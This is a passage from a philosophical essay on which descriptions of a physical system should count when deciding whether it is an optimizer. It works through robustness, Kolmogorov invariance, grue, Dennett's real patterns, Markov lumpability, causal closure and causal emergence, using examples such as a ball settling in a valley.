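Nozick's theory also leaves open whether invariance reveals something about the world or the conventions that fix the transformations. Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, contend that modern physics depends on convention but may still produce objective representations of reality. The corresponding hope for optimization is that people could choose D partly by convention without making the verdict arbitrary.

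### Agreement between independent methods

Scientists often trust a result more if they can reach it in several ways. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a thing *robust* if it stays the same across a variety of independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it. We take a table to be real largely because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could affect both senses in the same way. Wimsatt recommends finding out how far the agreement extends and explaining the cases where it fails.

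His argument for relying on robustness is partly arithmetical. If three independent methods each fail one time in ten, all three fail only one time in a thousand. A long chain of reasoning, by contrast, fails if any step does, so each extra step makes it less reliable.

The invariance criterion resembles the chain more than the set of independent methods, because one negative result disqualifies a system. Suppose D contained a hundred descriptions, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of giving a false negative for a genuine optimizer. The optimizer would then pass under all of them only about 13 per cent of the time. Wimsatt's arithmetic thus seems to favour a rule that tolerates some negative results.

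However, a description can give a misleading "no" only if there is already a fact about whether the system is an optimizer, just as an instrument can be wrong about a table only because the table exists independently of it. Wimsatt treats agreement as fallible evidence of something that exists independently of the methods, whereas the invariance criterion, like Nozick's theory, makes agreement part of what the fact consists in. Someone who believes that optimizers exist independently of descriptions therefore has reason to tolerate an occasional "no", but someone who wants to define optimizers by invariance does not have that reason.

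Wimsatt also warns that agreement between methods can be misleading if they share a hidden assumption. His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But in his own experiments with flour beetles, it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade traced the conflict to five unrealistic assumptions, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five.

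Descriptions can share assumptions too. Recording the ball's position in centimetres, inches or 64-centimetre strips gives the answer yes in all three cases, but none of these descriptions includes the grass and the air, where the information about the ball's starting point goes. Their agreement therefore cannot show whether the answer depends on that omission.

Philosophers still dispute what makes methods different enough for their agreement to count. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) notes that Bayesian accounts, which treat evidence in terms of probability, have typically appealed to probabilistic independence, and examines the limits of Jonah Schupbach's more recent alternative. On Schupbach's account, another method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. This suggests a way to judge a proposed addition to D. Adding a description that includes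 the grass and the air would test whether the contraction came from ignoring them, while adding one in inches would test hardly anything.

### Scores that agree up to a constant

Since strict agreement is so demanding, one might ask only that different descriptions give similar scores. Algorithmic information theory has a result of this kind. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that a string's complexities in the two languages never differ by more than c bits.

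The proof uses an interpreter, written in language P, that runs programs written in language Q. Let the interpreter's length be c bits. If the shortest Q program for some string has n bits, then the interpreter followed by that program prints the same string in P using n + c bits. The string's complexity in P is therefore at most c bits higher than in Q. An interpreter for P written in Q gives a bound in the other direction, and the larger of the two lengths serves as the constant. Neither interpreter depends on the string, so one constant works for all strings.

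If c is 100,000 bits, the theorem is useful for a string of a billion coin flips but not for a string of twenty. For any particular string, someone can design a general-purpose language in which a one-bit program prints it.

The commenter who raised the problem of dummy variables hoped that observers' measures of optimization would likewise agree to within a constant. For some classes of descriptions they do. Suppose one observer gives every state a weight of 1, and another gives each state some weight between 1 and 4. Changing from the first set of weights to the second multiplies the sizes of the basin and the target set each by some factor between 1 and 4. The ratio between them can therefore change by at most a factor of 4, which is 2 bits, whatever the system.

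There is also a limit on how much coarse-graining into equal blocks can lower the contraction. If the basin consists of whole blocks of 64 states, the limit is log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The ball's contraction falls by 5 bits when we change from centimetres to strips. With blocks of 512 states, the limit is 9 bits, and the ball's contraction falls by 8.

Other changes of description can alter the contraction without limit. If the target set runs from 0 to a millionth, the contraction is 19.9 bits in x but only 2.0 bits in the tenth root of x, and the gap keeps growing as the target set shrinks towards zero. Adding dummy variables can also raise the contraction without limit.

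Even where a constant exists, it may be too large for a score under one description to settle the verdict under the others. With a threshold of one bit and a constant of c bits, a system needs a score of at least 1 + c under one description to guarantee a yes under all the others. If c is 9, it needs 10 bits, so the ball's 8 bits guarantee neither a yes nor a no under the others. If c is greater than 1, no score under a single description can guarantee a no elsewhere, because a system that scores zero under one description could still score above the threshold under another.

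For physical systems with enormous scores, however, a large constant does little harm. The special bottle cap that lets water in but not out scored 10 bits per molecule, and a litre of water contains about 3.3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so an uncertainty of a million bits would make no practical difference. This version of the criterion therefore works better for comparing strong optimizers than for deciding whether a weak one qualifies.

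### Agreement in most descriptions

Another way to relax the criterion is to require a yes under most descriptions in D. But defining "most" requires a measure over descriptions, and choosing one raises the same problem as choosing a measure over states.

Suppose we describe the valley in eleven ways, by dividing it into equal strips that are 1, 2, 4 or 8 centimetres wide, and so on up to 1,024. The ball scores at least one bit in the nine descriptions with the narrowest strips and 0 bits in the other two. Suppose we instead use every way of sorting the 1,024 positions into two blocks. The ball can come to rest at any of the four positions on the floor, depending on where it starts, so it scores a bit only if all four are in the same block, which happens in about one case in eight. The ball therefore passes by a large majority when we use the strips but fails by a large majority when we use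 the pairs of blocks.

The rule is also easy to manipulate. We could outvote any awkward descriptions in D by adding enough relabelled copies of the description by centimetres. Under the strict criterion the copies would have no effect, because no number of yeses can cancel a no. A majority rule would need some guarantee that the descriptions are independent in something like Wimsatt's sense, and an agreed way to weight them.

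### Goals that translate

A quantity can vary between descriptions in an orderly way. Suppes (2000), in *Invariance, Symmetry and Meaning*, examines why the fundamental equations of physics are only *covariant*, not invariant. Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, illustrates the difference. If we rotate the coordinate axes, the numbers for force and acceleration both change, but they change together, so the equation still holds.

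We could ask the same of goals. A goal's target set in one description would have to correspond to its target set in any other, though the goal could look different and earn a different score in each. The quantity x and its tenth root meet this condition, since their target sets contain the same situations under different names. The strict criterion would call this system undetermined, because only one of the scores reaches one bit.

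Translation is more demanding than the strict criterion in one respect. Suppose a house has a thermostat indoors and a ball in a hollow in the garden, and D contains two descriptions, one that records only the room's temperature and one that records only the ball's position. The verdict is yes under both, so under the strict criterion the house and garden together are an optimizer relative to D. But the temperature's target is unrelated to the ball's, and translation would reveal the mismatch.

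But translation is not enough by itself. A relabelling translates every target set, including one the same size as its basin, so the condition excludes nothing if D contains only relabellings. Coarse-graining can also make a goal trivial, as when the description by halves turns the valley floor into the whole valley. We would have to require that the translated target set still be much smaller than the translated basin, which would again need a threshold and a measure.

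Some quantities stay the same under a wide class of relabellings. Suppes discusses one example, entropy in ergodic theory, the mathematical study of how systems that change over time behave in the long run. If we can relabel one random process to obtain another without changing any probabilities, the two have the same entropy. A fair coin produces one bit per toss whether we record heads and tails or ones and zeros. Contraction is also unchanged by any relabelling that carries the measure over.

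### Agreement across a class and choice of a best description

All these versions compare several descriptions. Another approach is to try to find the single best description and use it alone to judge whether a system is optimizing. Flint does this when he insists on describing a computer by its atoms, and so does Yudkowsky when he posits a mind only if that shortens the total description. The commenter who hoped for an analogue of Kolmogorov's theorem suggested both Occam's razor, which selects one description, and agreement to within a constant, which is a requirement on many.

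Selection gives a definite verdict whenever the rule picks a single variable, but the verdict then depends on the rule. Suppose we choose the variable with the shortest formula, and x has a slightly shorter formula than its tenth root, so the verdict is yes. In a slightly different notation, the tenth root might have the shorter formula, and the verdict would become no although the system had not changed. If D contained both variables, the system would be undetermined in either notation, which seems more accurate.

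Requiring agreement removes the need to find a best description. Physicists do not have to decide which observer in relativity is the right one, and Freeborn's rule does not require a physical variable to be uniquely privileged. The difficulty is deciding which descriptions D should include. One could combine the approaches by admitting every description whose length is within, say, ten bits of the shortest. Near-ties would then no longer change the verdict, but the ten-bit margin would need a justification, since a wider margin admits more descriptions and so can shorten the list of optimizers but never lengthen it.

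## When is the choice of admissible descriptions circular?

Any rule for choosing the admissible class D needs a justification, and that justification can depend on the notion of an optimizer that D is supposed to help define. This happens if we admit only the descriptions under which familiar optimizers pass. Admitting only the descriptions that observers find useful can also be circular, because observers are themselves agents. Other rules depend on an earlier choice, such as the language in which simplicity is measured or the observables from which descriptions are built. Most of the literature on these problems concerns induction, patterns and physical variables, so the applications to optimizers below are illustrations, not established results.

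### Admitting the descriptions that give the expected answer

Suppose someone is certain that the ball in the valley is an optimizer, and removes the description by halves from D because the ball fails under it. If we allowed this for each system separately, D would shrink to the descriptions under which that system passes, and even the steel plate would count as an optimizer if it passed under a single description.

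A more careful version uses one D for all systems. We list some undisputed optimizers, say a heated house with a thermostat, a growing tree and Flint's square-root program, and admit every description under which they all pass. This D can still give surprising results for systems not on the list. But we learn nothing about the listed systems from it, because we chose it so that they would pass, and the steel plate would have passed too if we had listed it.

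Freeborn makes the corresponding demand of variables in physics. A variable's relation to a system's behaviour has to survive a range of changes, and that range must not be defined as the cases in which the relation happens to work. Otherwise a physicist could excuse any failure by declaring afterwards that the change was a relevant one, and every successful variable would be invariant by definition.

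Nelson Goodman's view of logic might offer a reply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, he thought that even the rules of logic are justified only by their fit with the inferences we already find valid. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we trust less, and continue until the rules and inferences agree. John Rawls later called this method *reflective equilibrium*. In the same way, familiar optimizers could guide our choice of D, and D could in turn change our minds about whether some of them are optimizers.

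This seems a fair defence, provided that our judgements about familiar cases can be overruled. In logic they can, partly because the rules must also be coherent, reasonably easy to apply and, as far as possible, independent of subject matter. If we exclude the description by halves only because the ball fails under it, nothing could ever count against the ball.

### Admitting the descriptions that observers find useful

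We could instead admit the descriptions that help observers predict and control things. But an observer needs goals to find something useful, and researchers such as Altair treat systems with goals as a subclass of optimizers. We would therefore have to identify some optimizers before we could decide which descriptions to admit, even though we need those descriptions to identify optimizers. Counting only human observers avoids the circle, but then whether a tree is an optimizer depends partly on facts about people. One reader of Flint's essay argued that his definition already has this problem, because in practice the verdict depends on whether the target set feels like a natural class, which depends on what the observer has seen before.

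In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) considers frames of 900 dots, printed in ten rows of ninety. The program that prints them alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and random noise then spoils some of the dots. Transmitting a frame by giving the colour of each dot in turn takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls this list the bit map. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with that description.

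If nine dots have the wrong colour, one can describe the bars and list the nine exceptions. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine dots out of 900, so the list takes about 70 bits, compared with 900 bits for giving the colour of every dot. If 225 dots are wrong, the list takes about 725 bits, and describing the bars still saves some space. If 450 are wrong, the list takes about 895 bits, and describing the bars and giving the number of errors uses up the remaining five. Dennett prints one frame so noisy that describing the bars saves nothing, and readers have to take his word that the same program produced it.

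Dennett argues that a frame of 900 dots cannot be compressed just by naming it "F" and transmitting the letter, because the name has to belong to a general system that gives every possible frame a different name. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the longest names would be as long as the bit map. This requirement rules out a code invented to favour one system.

An optimizer could be a real pattern in this sense. Dennett discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, a grid of about ten trillion cells could contain a computer that plays chess. Predicting what happens next from the cells alone would require calculating trillions of them through many thousands of steps, but someone who knew which groups of cells stood for which pieces could often predict it by looking for a good move.

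It is less clear whether the compression standard removes observers from the choice of D. Dennett says that a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, which links it loosely to observers. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the bars and accepts many errors. Brown has found order in what Jones takes to be noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder. Both make money, and Dennett sees no reason to say that only one has found the real pattern.

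The invariance criterion allows D to include both, but compression admits too many descriptions. Recording the ball's position to the nearest centimetre takes 10 bits per reading. If the ball starts in the western half it stays there, so anyone who knows this needs only 9 bits per reading. After a few readings, the division into halves has saved more bits than it takes to state, so it captures a real pattern. If we admit it to D for that reason, the ball's status becomes undetermined.

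We could require a larger saving from compression, but someone would have to decide how large. For Dennett, the right trade-off between brevity and accuracy depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do. He adds that evolution and culture have made most of these decisions for us. We can therefore use compression to determine whether a pattern exists without mentioning observers, but we have to refer to them when choosing among the many patterns that exist.

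### Admitting the simplest descriptions

A preference for simplicity depends on a vocabulary, even though it seems to avoid observers. Goodman's best-known example uses two invented words and some future date t. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. *Bleen* has the same definition with green and blue swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the second implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue.

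Whether a word is tied to a particular time depends on the language in which one defines it. If "green" and "blue" are basic words, the definition of "grue" mentions a date and "green" is simple. But if "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, speakers have to define "green" as grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen. The objection that "grue" mentions a date therefore assumes a language in which "green" and "blue" are basic.

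We can do something similar to the ball. Take its position in centimetres, add the number of seconds since midnight, and go back to 1 after 1,024. Call the result the ball's *drift position*. When the ball is at rest, its drift position rises by one every second and passes through all 1,024 values in about 17 minutes. The only set of drift positions that the ball never leaves is the full set, so the contraction is 0 bits and the verdict is no. Drift position looks needlessly complicated, but someone who had grown up with it would define ordinary position as drift position minus the seconds since midnight. Each person would think that the other had added a clock. (Relabellings leave the contraction unchanged only if the labels stay fixed over time, as these do not.)

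Goodman's own solution was that we prefer "green" because it has become *entrenched* through successful use in many past predictions. D could likewise consist of the variables scientists have long relied on. Someone could list these without mentioning optimizers, so the rule would not be circular. But scientists with a different history might rely on other variables, and so might disagree with us about which systems are optimizers.

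Another reply is that the two vocabularies are not equal. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that perfect symmetry holds only in contrived cases, such as when we translate all of science into grue-like terms. The two versions would then probably be notations for the same facts, and no theory of induction should have to choose between them. In ordinary cases, he argues, facts distinguish green from grue, and a theory of induction can use them.

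The ball fits this analysis well. If we relabel only the ball, the two descriptions disagree, because its resting place seems to move while the valley stays still. If we relabel the valley too, its floor moves with the ball, and the ball ends up on the floor in both descriptions.

Norton warns that two descriptions may state different facts even if one can be translated into the other. With suitable units, the gravitational potential around a mass is −1/r and the electrical potential around a positive charge is 1/r, where r is the distance. Changing the sign turns one into the other, but masses attract each other and like charges repel. By contrast, adding a constant to a gravitational potential changes nothing physical, because only differences in potential affect how things move. Both conclusions come from physics, not from assumptions about optimization, so D can include changes of the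 second kind without circularity.

Replacing everyday vocabulary with algorithmic information theory still leaves a choice of language. *Solomonoff prediction*, a general method of forecasting, gives higher initial probabilities to hypotheses with shorter programs. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length depends on the language, which is fixed here by a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized general-purpose computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) regards this dependence as a nuisance that arises only in specially designed cases. One criterion it considers is to call a machine natural if some agreed reference machine can imitate it with a short program, but the treatise admits that there is no consensus on the reference machine. The criterion therefore identifies machines close to a given reference machine but provides no way to choose that reference machine.

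*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) is more optimistic. Someone whose language contains only "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" once and then use the short words, so the choice of vocabulary matters less as learning problems get larger. A related reply is that predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate. No computer can carry out Solomonoff prediction exactly, and a common answer to that problem is to use computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this answer conflicts with the reply about convergence, because computable approximations do not always converge.

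Neither kind of convergence helps much in choosing between variables. Observing more emeralds would eventually separate green from grue, because the two hypotheses make different predictions after t. Describing a system by x or by its tenth root gives the same predictions, so no amount of data can decide between them. The formulas are also too short for the length added by translating between the variables to become negligible.

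### Building on observables that somebody has already chosen

A description may be neutral about optimizers and still depend on an earlier choice of what to measure. Dennett's bit map, for example, depends on first treating the data as 900 dots, each black or white.

Researchers who study natural abstractions, summaries that very different observers are expected to arrive at, have debated a version of this problem. They wanted to define dogs by the general statistical properties of dogs, but calculating those properties requires knowing which animals are dogs. They answered that clustering programs, which sort data into groups, routinely work despite the same circularity.

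Suppose we want to divide four dogs into two groups by height and weight. The beagle is 35 centimetres tall and weighs 12 kilograms, the bulldog 35 and 24, the whippet 50 and 12, and the Samoyed 50 and 24. Each group's centre is the average height and weight of its members, and each dog belongs to the group with the nearest centre. We start with the beagle and the whippet as the centres. The bulldog is 12 units from the beagle and about 19 from the whippet, so it joins the beagle. The Samoyed likewise joins the whippet. The new centres are (35, 18) and (50, 18). Every dog is still nearest to its own group's centre, so the program stops with a short group and a tall group.

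A different guess can lead to a different result. If we start with the beagle and the bulldog, the program stops with a light group and a heavy group. A common remedy is to try several guesses and keep the grouping with the smallest sum of squared distances between the dogs and their centres. That sum is 144 for short and tall, and 225 for light and heavy, so we keep the short and tall groups.

A commenter objected that this only moves the problem. To cluster dogs by fur, bark or genome, we must already know that these features matter, out of a nearly infinite number we could have measured. One of the researchers replied that there are two kinds of circular definition. If we define x as y + 1 and y as x − 1, we have written the same equation twice, and x can be any number. If we define x as y + 1 and y as half of x, the definitions still refer to each other, but x must be 2 and y must be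 1. Clustering is of the second kind, because the rule for assigning points to clusters and the rule for finding cluster centres are different equations. These may have several solutions, but usually not many. The researcher granted, however, that the axes must still be chosen separately.

That freedom can change which grouping of the four dogs wins. If we weigh them in pounds, the weights become about 26.5 and 52.9. The sum of squared distances rises to about 700 for short and tall but stays at 225 for light and heavy, so light and heavy now wins. Dividing each measurement by its spread among the dogs would remove the units, but the two groupings would then tie exactly.

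The researchers address the choice of axes by looking for clusters that stay the same across a wide variety of axes. Dogs probably form such a cluster, whether we look at genomes or at faces and fur. This is also an invariance criterion, with axes in place of descriptions, and it needs its own admissible class. The commenter made a similar point, that the stability is interesting but holds among axes we already know to be relevant.

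### Defining optimizers and descriptions together

The reply about equations suggests a way to defend the first circular definition. We could define optimizers as the systems that pass under every admissible description, and admissible descriptions as those under which every optimizer passes. These are two different equations, so together they might determine both terms. We can test this on the ball and the steel plate by describing each in three ways: by its own states, by its own states plus ten dummy variables, and together with every atom of its surroundings in a sealed region.

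| Description | Ball | Plate |
|---|---|---|
| Own states | Yes | No |
| Own states plus dummy variables | Yes | Yes |
| Every atom, surroundings included | No | No |

The equations have three solutions. If only the description with dummy variables is admissible, the ball and the plate are both optimizers. If the first two descriptions are admissible, only the ball is. If all three are admissible, neither is. Which solution we reach depends on where we start. If we start by believing that the ball is an optimizer, we reach the second solution, and if we start by believing that both systems are, we reach the first.

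So this circle is not empty, but its result is just our initial opinions made consistent. Freeborn describes a similar loop in physics, where we might use a theory to identify the important variables as those that survive irrelevant changes, and the irrelevant changes as those that preserve the important variables. His solution is to require independent support for the theory's assumptions.

### Could someone who had never classified an optimizer specify D?

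We can test whether the rule for D is circular by giving it to someone who knows physics and mathematics but has never classified any system as an optimizer. Before anyone works out whether any of the systems is an optimizer, we ask this person which descriptions on a list the rule admits. If they need to ask which systems are optimizers, the rule is circular.

A rule is circular if it admits descriptions because trees and thermostats count as optimizers under them. "Descriptions that agents find useful" is also circular, unless we can recognize agents without appealing to optimization. "Descriptions that compress the record" is not circular if we specify the record, the language and the required saving without looking at which systems would then count as optimizers. Admitting changes of units, or the addition of a constant to a gravitational potential, is not circular either.

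Freeborn's best example of an independently specified range comes from magnets. A magnet loses its magnetism above a critical temperature, and near that temperature many magnets with different microscopic structures behave alike on large scales. Physicists group these magnets into a *universality class*, which they specify by features such as the number of dimensions, the symmetry and the range of the interactions. They can check these features without observing the behaviour, so the claim that all systems with these features behave alike could turn out to be false. If the class were defined as everything that behaves this way, the claim would be true by definition.

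Physicists may well have discovered which features matter by studying the behaviour itself. Freeborn thinks this does no harm, as long as others can now check the features separately. The same should hold for D. Researchers can get their ideas by thinking about thermostats and trees, as long as someone who has never considered whether either is an optimizer can apply the resulting rule.

Passing the test is not enough to justify a rule. A rule that admits only variables whose English names begin with a vowel would pass, as would one that admits kilograms but not pounds. A good rule also needs a reason why disagreement among the descriptions it admits should count against a system. The commenter who objected to the clustering of dogs admired thermodynamics because, in their account, it began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at entropy and macrostates. One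 could likewise begin with how a system's states change over time and ask whether that alone favours some descriptions. For instance, we can state the ball's law of motion without referring to clock time if we use ordinary position, but not if we use drift position.

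## Can a system's own dynamics pick out the right coarse-grainings?

We might admit a coarse-graining to D only if it has its own law of motion, meaning that we can predict how its blocks change without knowing the details inside them. We can apply this rule without first classifying any optimizers, so it avoids the circularity of choosing descriptions by the classifications they produce. Researchers have developed several versions of the rule to explain prediction and causation rather than optimization, so the applications to optimizers below and the short proof about reversible systems are illustrations.

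### Lumpability

The simplest version applies to a *Markov chain*, a system whose present state alone fixes the probability of each possible next state. A grouping is *lumpable* if, from every state in a block, the chance of moving to each other block is the same. The blocks then form a Markov chain themselves. Consider a chain with three states:

| From | To a1 | To a2 | To b |
|---|---|---|---|
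| a1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The grouping of a1 with a2 passes because the chance of moving to b is 0.5 from either state. The chance of moving from b into the block is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. In the long run, moves into b must balance moves out of it, so 0.5 times the time spent in the block must equal 0.1 times the time spent in b. The system therefore spends five times as long in b as in the block, or five-sixths of its time.

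Grouping a2 with b fails because the chance of moving to a1 is 0.4 from a2 but only 0.05 from b. For an observer who sees only the block, the chance that the system returns to a1 at the next step depends on how long it has been in the block. That chance is about 18 per cent just after the system leaves a1, about 8 per cent if it stays one more step, and about 7 per cent after a long stay. Grouping a1 with b fails in the same way.

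The other two groupings of these states are lumpable in every system. The finest puts each state in its own block, so no block contains two states with different transition probabilities. The coarsest puts all the states in one block, which the system never leaves. If we admitted every lumpable grouping, D would always include this single-block grouping, under which every system fails the test for optimization.

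We could exclude the single block by hand, but lumpability would still give mixed results for the ball in the valley and the row of four rotating digits:

| Description | Lumpable? | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, by centimetre | Yes | 8 bits |
| Ball, by 64-centimetre strip | No | 3 bits |
| Ball, by half of the valley | Yes | 0 bits |
| Digits, x only | No | 1 bit, for three steps |
| Digits, number of 1s | Yes | 0 bits |

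Requiring groupings to be lumpable gives the right result for the digits. Recording x alone fails because the next value of x depends on the digit beside it, so the illusory optimizer disappears. The requirement works badly for the ball. The strips fail because a ball in the last eight centimetres of a strip leaves within a second, while a ball further back does not. The halves pass because the ball never leaves the half it started in. The lopsided grouping that separates the four westernmost positions from the other 1,020 also passes, because a ball that starts in the small block leaves within a second and never comes back. The lumpable groupings therefore leave it undetermined whether the ball counts as an optimizer.

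For closed systems the result is more definite. Suppose a system has finitely many states and reversible dynamics. Every state then has a predecessor, and so does every block. In a lumpable grouping, each block leads to exactly one block. Since there are finitely many blocks and each has a predecessor, no two can lead to the same block. The blocks then have reversible dynamics of their own, and the contraction cannot exceed zero. So if we model a tree in a sealed plot this way, with every atom included, any grouping in which many starting blocks converge on a few is not lumpable.

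We could relax the rule and allow small differences between the states in a block, but someone would have to say how small. Physicists can sometimes avoid choosing this tolerance by hand. In the *renormalization group*, they replace each small patch of a material with one averaged value, and repeat. As Freeborn explains, this makes some differences between materials shrink and others grow. A difference that halves each round is below a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds, so physicists can ignore it on large scales. This works for magnets because physicists have a well-developed theory of this kind for them, but there seems to be none for thermostats or trees.

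### Starting from chosen observables

Another way to exclude the single block is to require that a grouping predict something specific. Shalizi and Moore apply this approach to an old dispute about thermodynamics in *What Is a Macrostate?*. If macrostates reflect only our ignorance of a system's molecules, they point out, an ice cube should melt because someone has become ignorant enough of it. But if macrostates are purely objective, it is hard to see why physicists can describe the same fluid successfully at several levels of detail.

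Their solution begins with whatever an observer can measure. Two histories of measurements belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. The causal states always form a Markov chain, and they are the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no information about the future of the chosen measurements.

Sometimes this procedure adds distinctions. For example, predicting a magnet's response to a field requires knowing which fields were applied to it earlier, unless the description includes its current magnetization. In other cases it removes them. The rod-shaped molecules of some liquid crystals are the same at both ends, so which end points up is a matter of chance, and the two directions should count as one.

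Shalizi and Moore also use causal states to explain why coarse descriptions can be better than detailed ones. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict the energy a millisecond later, an efficiency of 87 per cent. Specifying the state of every molecule takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, of which about half help predict the molecules' state a nanosecond later. They say that one set of variables *emerges* from another if it is a coarse-graining of the other and can be predicted more efficiently.

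The causal states form a single block only when earlier measurements don't help predict later ones. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, one reading doesn't help predict the next, so there is only one causal state.

The result still depends on the choice of measurements. We can see this with a simplified version of the procedure that splits blocks using the known law of motion instead of histories. Suppose one observer wants to predict whether the ball is on the valley floor. The two blocks "on the floor" and "off the floor" are not enough, because a ball off the floor might arrive in a second or in a minute. Splitting the second block until the grouping is lumpable produces one block for each number of seconds left, from 0 to 64. These 65 blocks narrow to one, a contraction of 6 bits if we count blocks. Another observer wants to predict which half of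 the valley contains the ball. That grouping is already lumpable, so the contraction is 0 bits.

Shalizi and Moore accept this dependence. They write that "Nature has no preferred questions", although the dynamics alone determine the causal states once someone has chosen the initial variables. Their method therefore yields one best grouping for each choice of initial variables, and a whole class of groupings if that choice is left open. To define D, we would have to say which initial variables count. The definition of causal states does not mention goals, but Shalizi and Moore describe the initial variables as the ones that intelligent creatures can observe and find interesting. If only agents have interests, relying on this choice would bring back the circularity.

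### Closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for coarse-grainings that are self-contained, whether or not anyone is interested in them. They use software as an analogy. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in its transistors. They ask when a natural system has a self-contained level like this, and define three kinds of closure.

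A coarse-grained process is *informationally closed* if also knowing the detailed states would not improve predictions of its future made from its own past. It is *causally closed* if its own history reflects every difference between detailed histories that affects its future. Rosas and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent. When two states of a three-state Markov chain are merged, both conditions hold exactly when those two states have the same chance of moving to the third. In the chain above, a1 and a2 satisfy this, since each moves to b with probability 0.5.

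*Computational closure* is weaker, requiring only that the causal states of the coarse-grained process be groupings of the causal states of the detailed one. Rosas and colleagues give an example with four states, in which states 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Let A stand for states 1 and 2, and B for states 3 and 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the letters behave like tosses of a fair coin, so the letter process has just one causal state. That state groups together all the causal states of the detailed process, so the letters are computationally closed. But they are not causally closed, because someone who sees the detailed state can predict the next letter with certainty.

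The property holds here only because of how the system starts. A grouping is *strongly lumpable*, the sense of "lumpable" used above, if its blocks form a Markov chain for any starting conditions, and *weakly lumpable* if they do so only for particular ones. Rosas and colleagues prove that strongly lumpable groupings of causal states guarantee causal closure, while weakly lumpable ones guarantee only computational closure.

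Their examples include a standard model of diffusion, in which molecules move between two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z of the n molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability qz/n, regardless of which ones they are. The number on the left is therefore causally closed.

The packets of heat in the metal bar behave in much the same way, so closure would allow describing the bar by the number of packets in its left half. But the two contractions calculated for the bar, 3.3 bits and 0.002 bits, both used that description and differed only in the measure, which closure does not determine. The measure could be taken from the dynamics by weighting each state by the share of time the system spends there in the long run, but then any target in which a system settles would again count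 as large. In the three-state chain, b has five-sixths of the weight, so if b is the target set, the contraction is log₂ (6 ÷ 5), or 0.26 bits. Counting states instead gives log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits.

Several coarse-grainings of the same system can be causally closed, so closure does not pick out a single one. For example, suppose a person moves at random through a network of two communities of ten nodes and three of twenty, with stronger links within communities than between them. In the model of Rosas and colleagues, the person's current community is causally closed with respect to their exact node, and so is the size of that community. In general, the causally closed coarse-grainings form a hierarchy from the finest to the coarsest.

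Some members of this hierarchy are not useful. If part of a system is pure noise, the noise is causally closed, because nothing predicts it. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy counts as a separate level. Rosas and colleagues therefore compare the models built from causal states, not the groupings themselves. Noise then reduces to a model with one state, and copies merge. Merging copies would help prevent someone from winning a majority vote in D by adding relabelled copies of a favourite description.

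Requiring informational closure would not rule out describing the ball by which half it is in. Rosas and colleagues show that any quantity that never changes is informationally closed, and they treat it as non-trivial if it can differ between runs. The half containing the ball meets both conditions. Their theory also assumes that a system's statistics do not change over time, and they leave extensions to future work. A ball whose statistics no longer change has already come to rest, so the theory does not currently cover the descent that makes the ball an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

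The example from Rosas and colleagues that comes closest to optimization is a *Hopfield network*, a simple model of memory made of units that are either on or off. The strengths of the connections store patterns, and the network tends to settle into a stored pattern from states that resemble it. Rosas and colleagues show that a short list of numbers, giving the similarity between the current state and each stored pattern, is closed. So a closed description can show the targets clearly, even though the definition of closure doesn't refer to goals, chosen observables or a distribution over interventions. Closure does need a finest description to start from, and what it implies about interventions holds only if that description leaves nothing out.

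The word "emergence" is also disputed in this literature. *Emergence* (2025), a review of work in physics, biology, sociology and computer science, reports the results on closure but finds it unclear how they relate to novelty, which some people take to define emergence.

### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel gives each grouping a score instead of simply admitting or rejecting it. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), he argues that a coarse description can reveal more about causes than a fully detailed one, which he calls *causal emergence*. His score, *effective information*, is the number of bits a system's current state provides about its next state when the system is set to each of its possible states equally often. The score is high if each state has a reliable effect and different states have different effects. In the original theory, the best grouping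 is the one with the highest score.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, illustrates this with a system of eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight states are equally likely, the next state is 1 seven times in eight, and effective information is about 0.54 bits. If states 1 to 7 are instead grouped as A and state 8 is called B, each leads to itself. When A and B are equally likely, effective information is 1 bit, so the coarse description is better by this measure.

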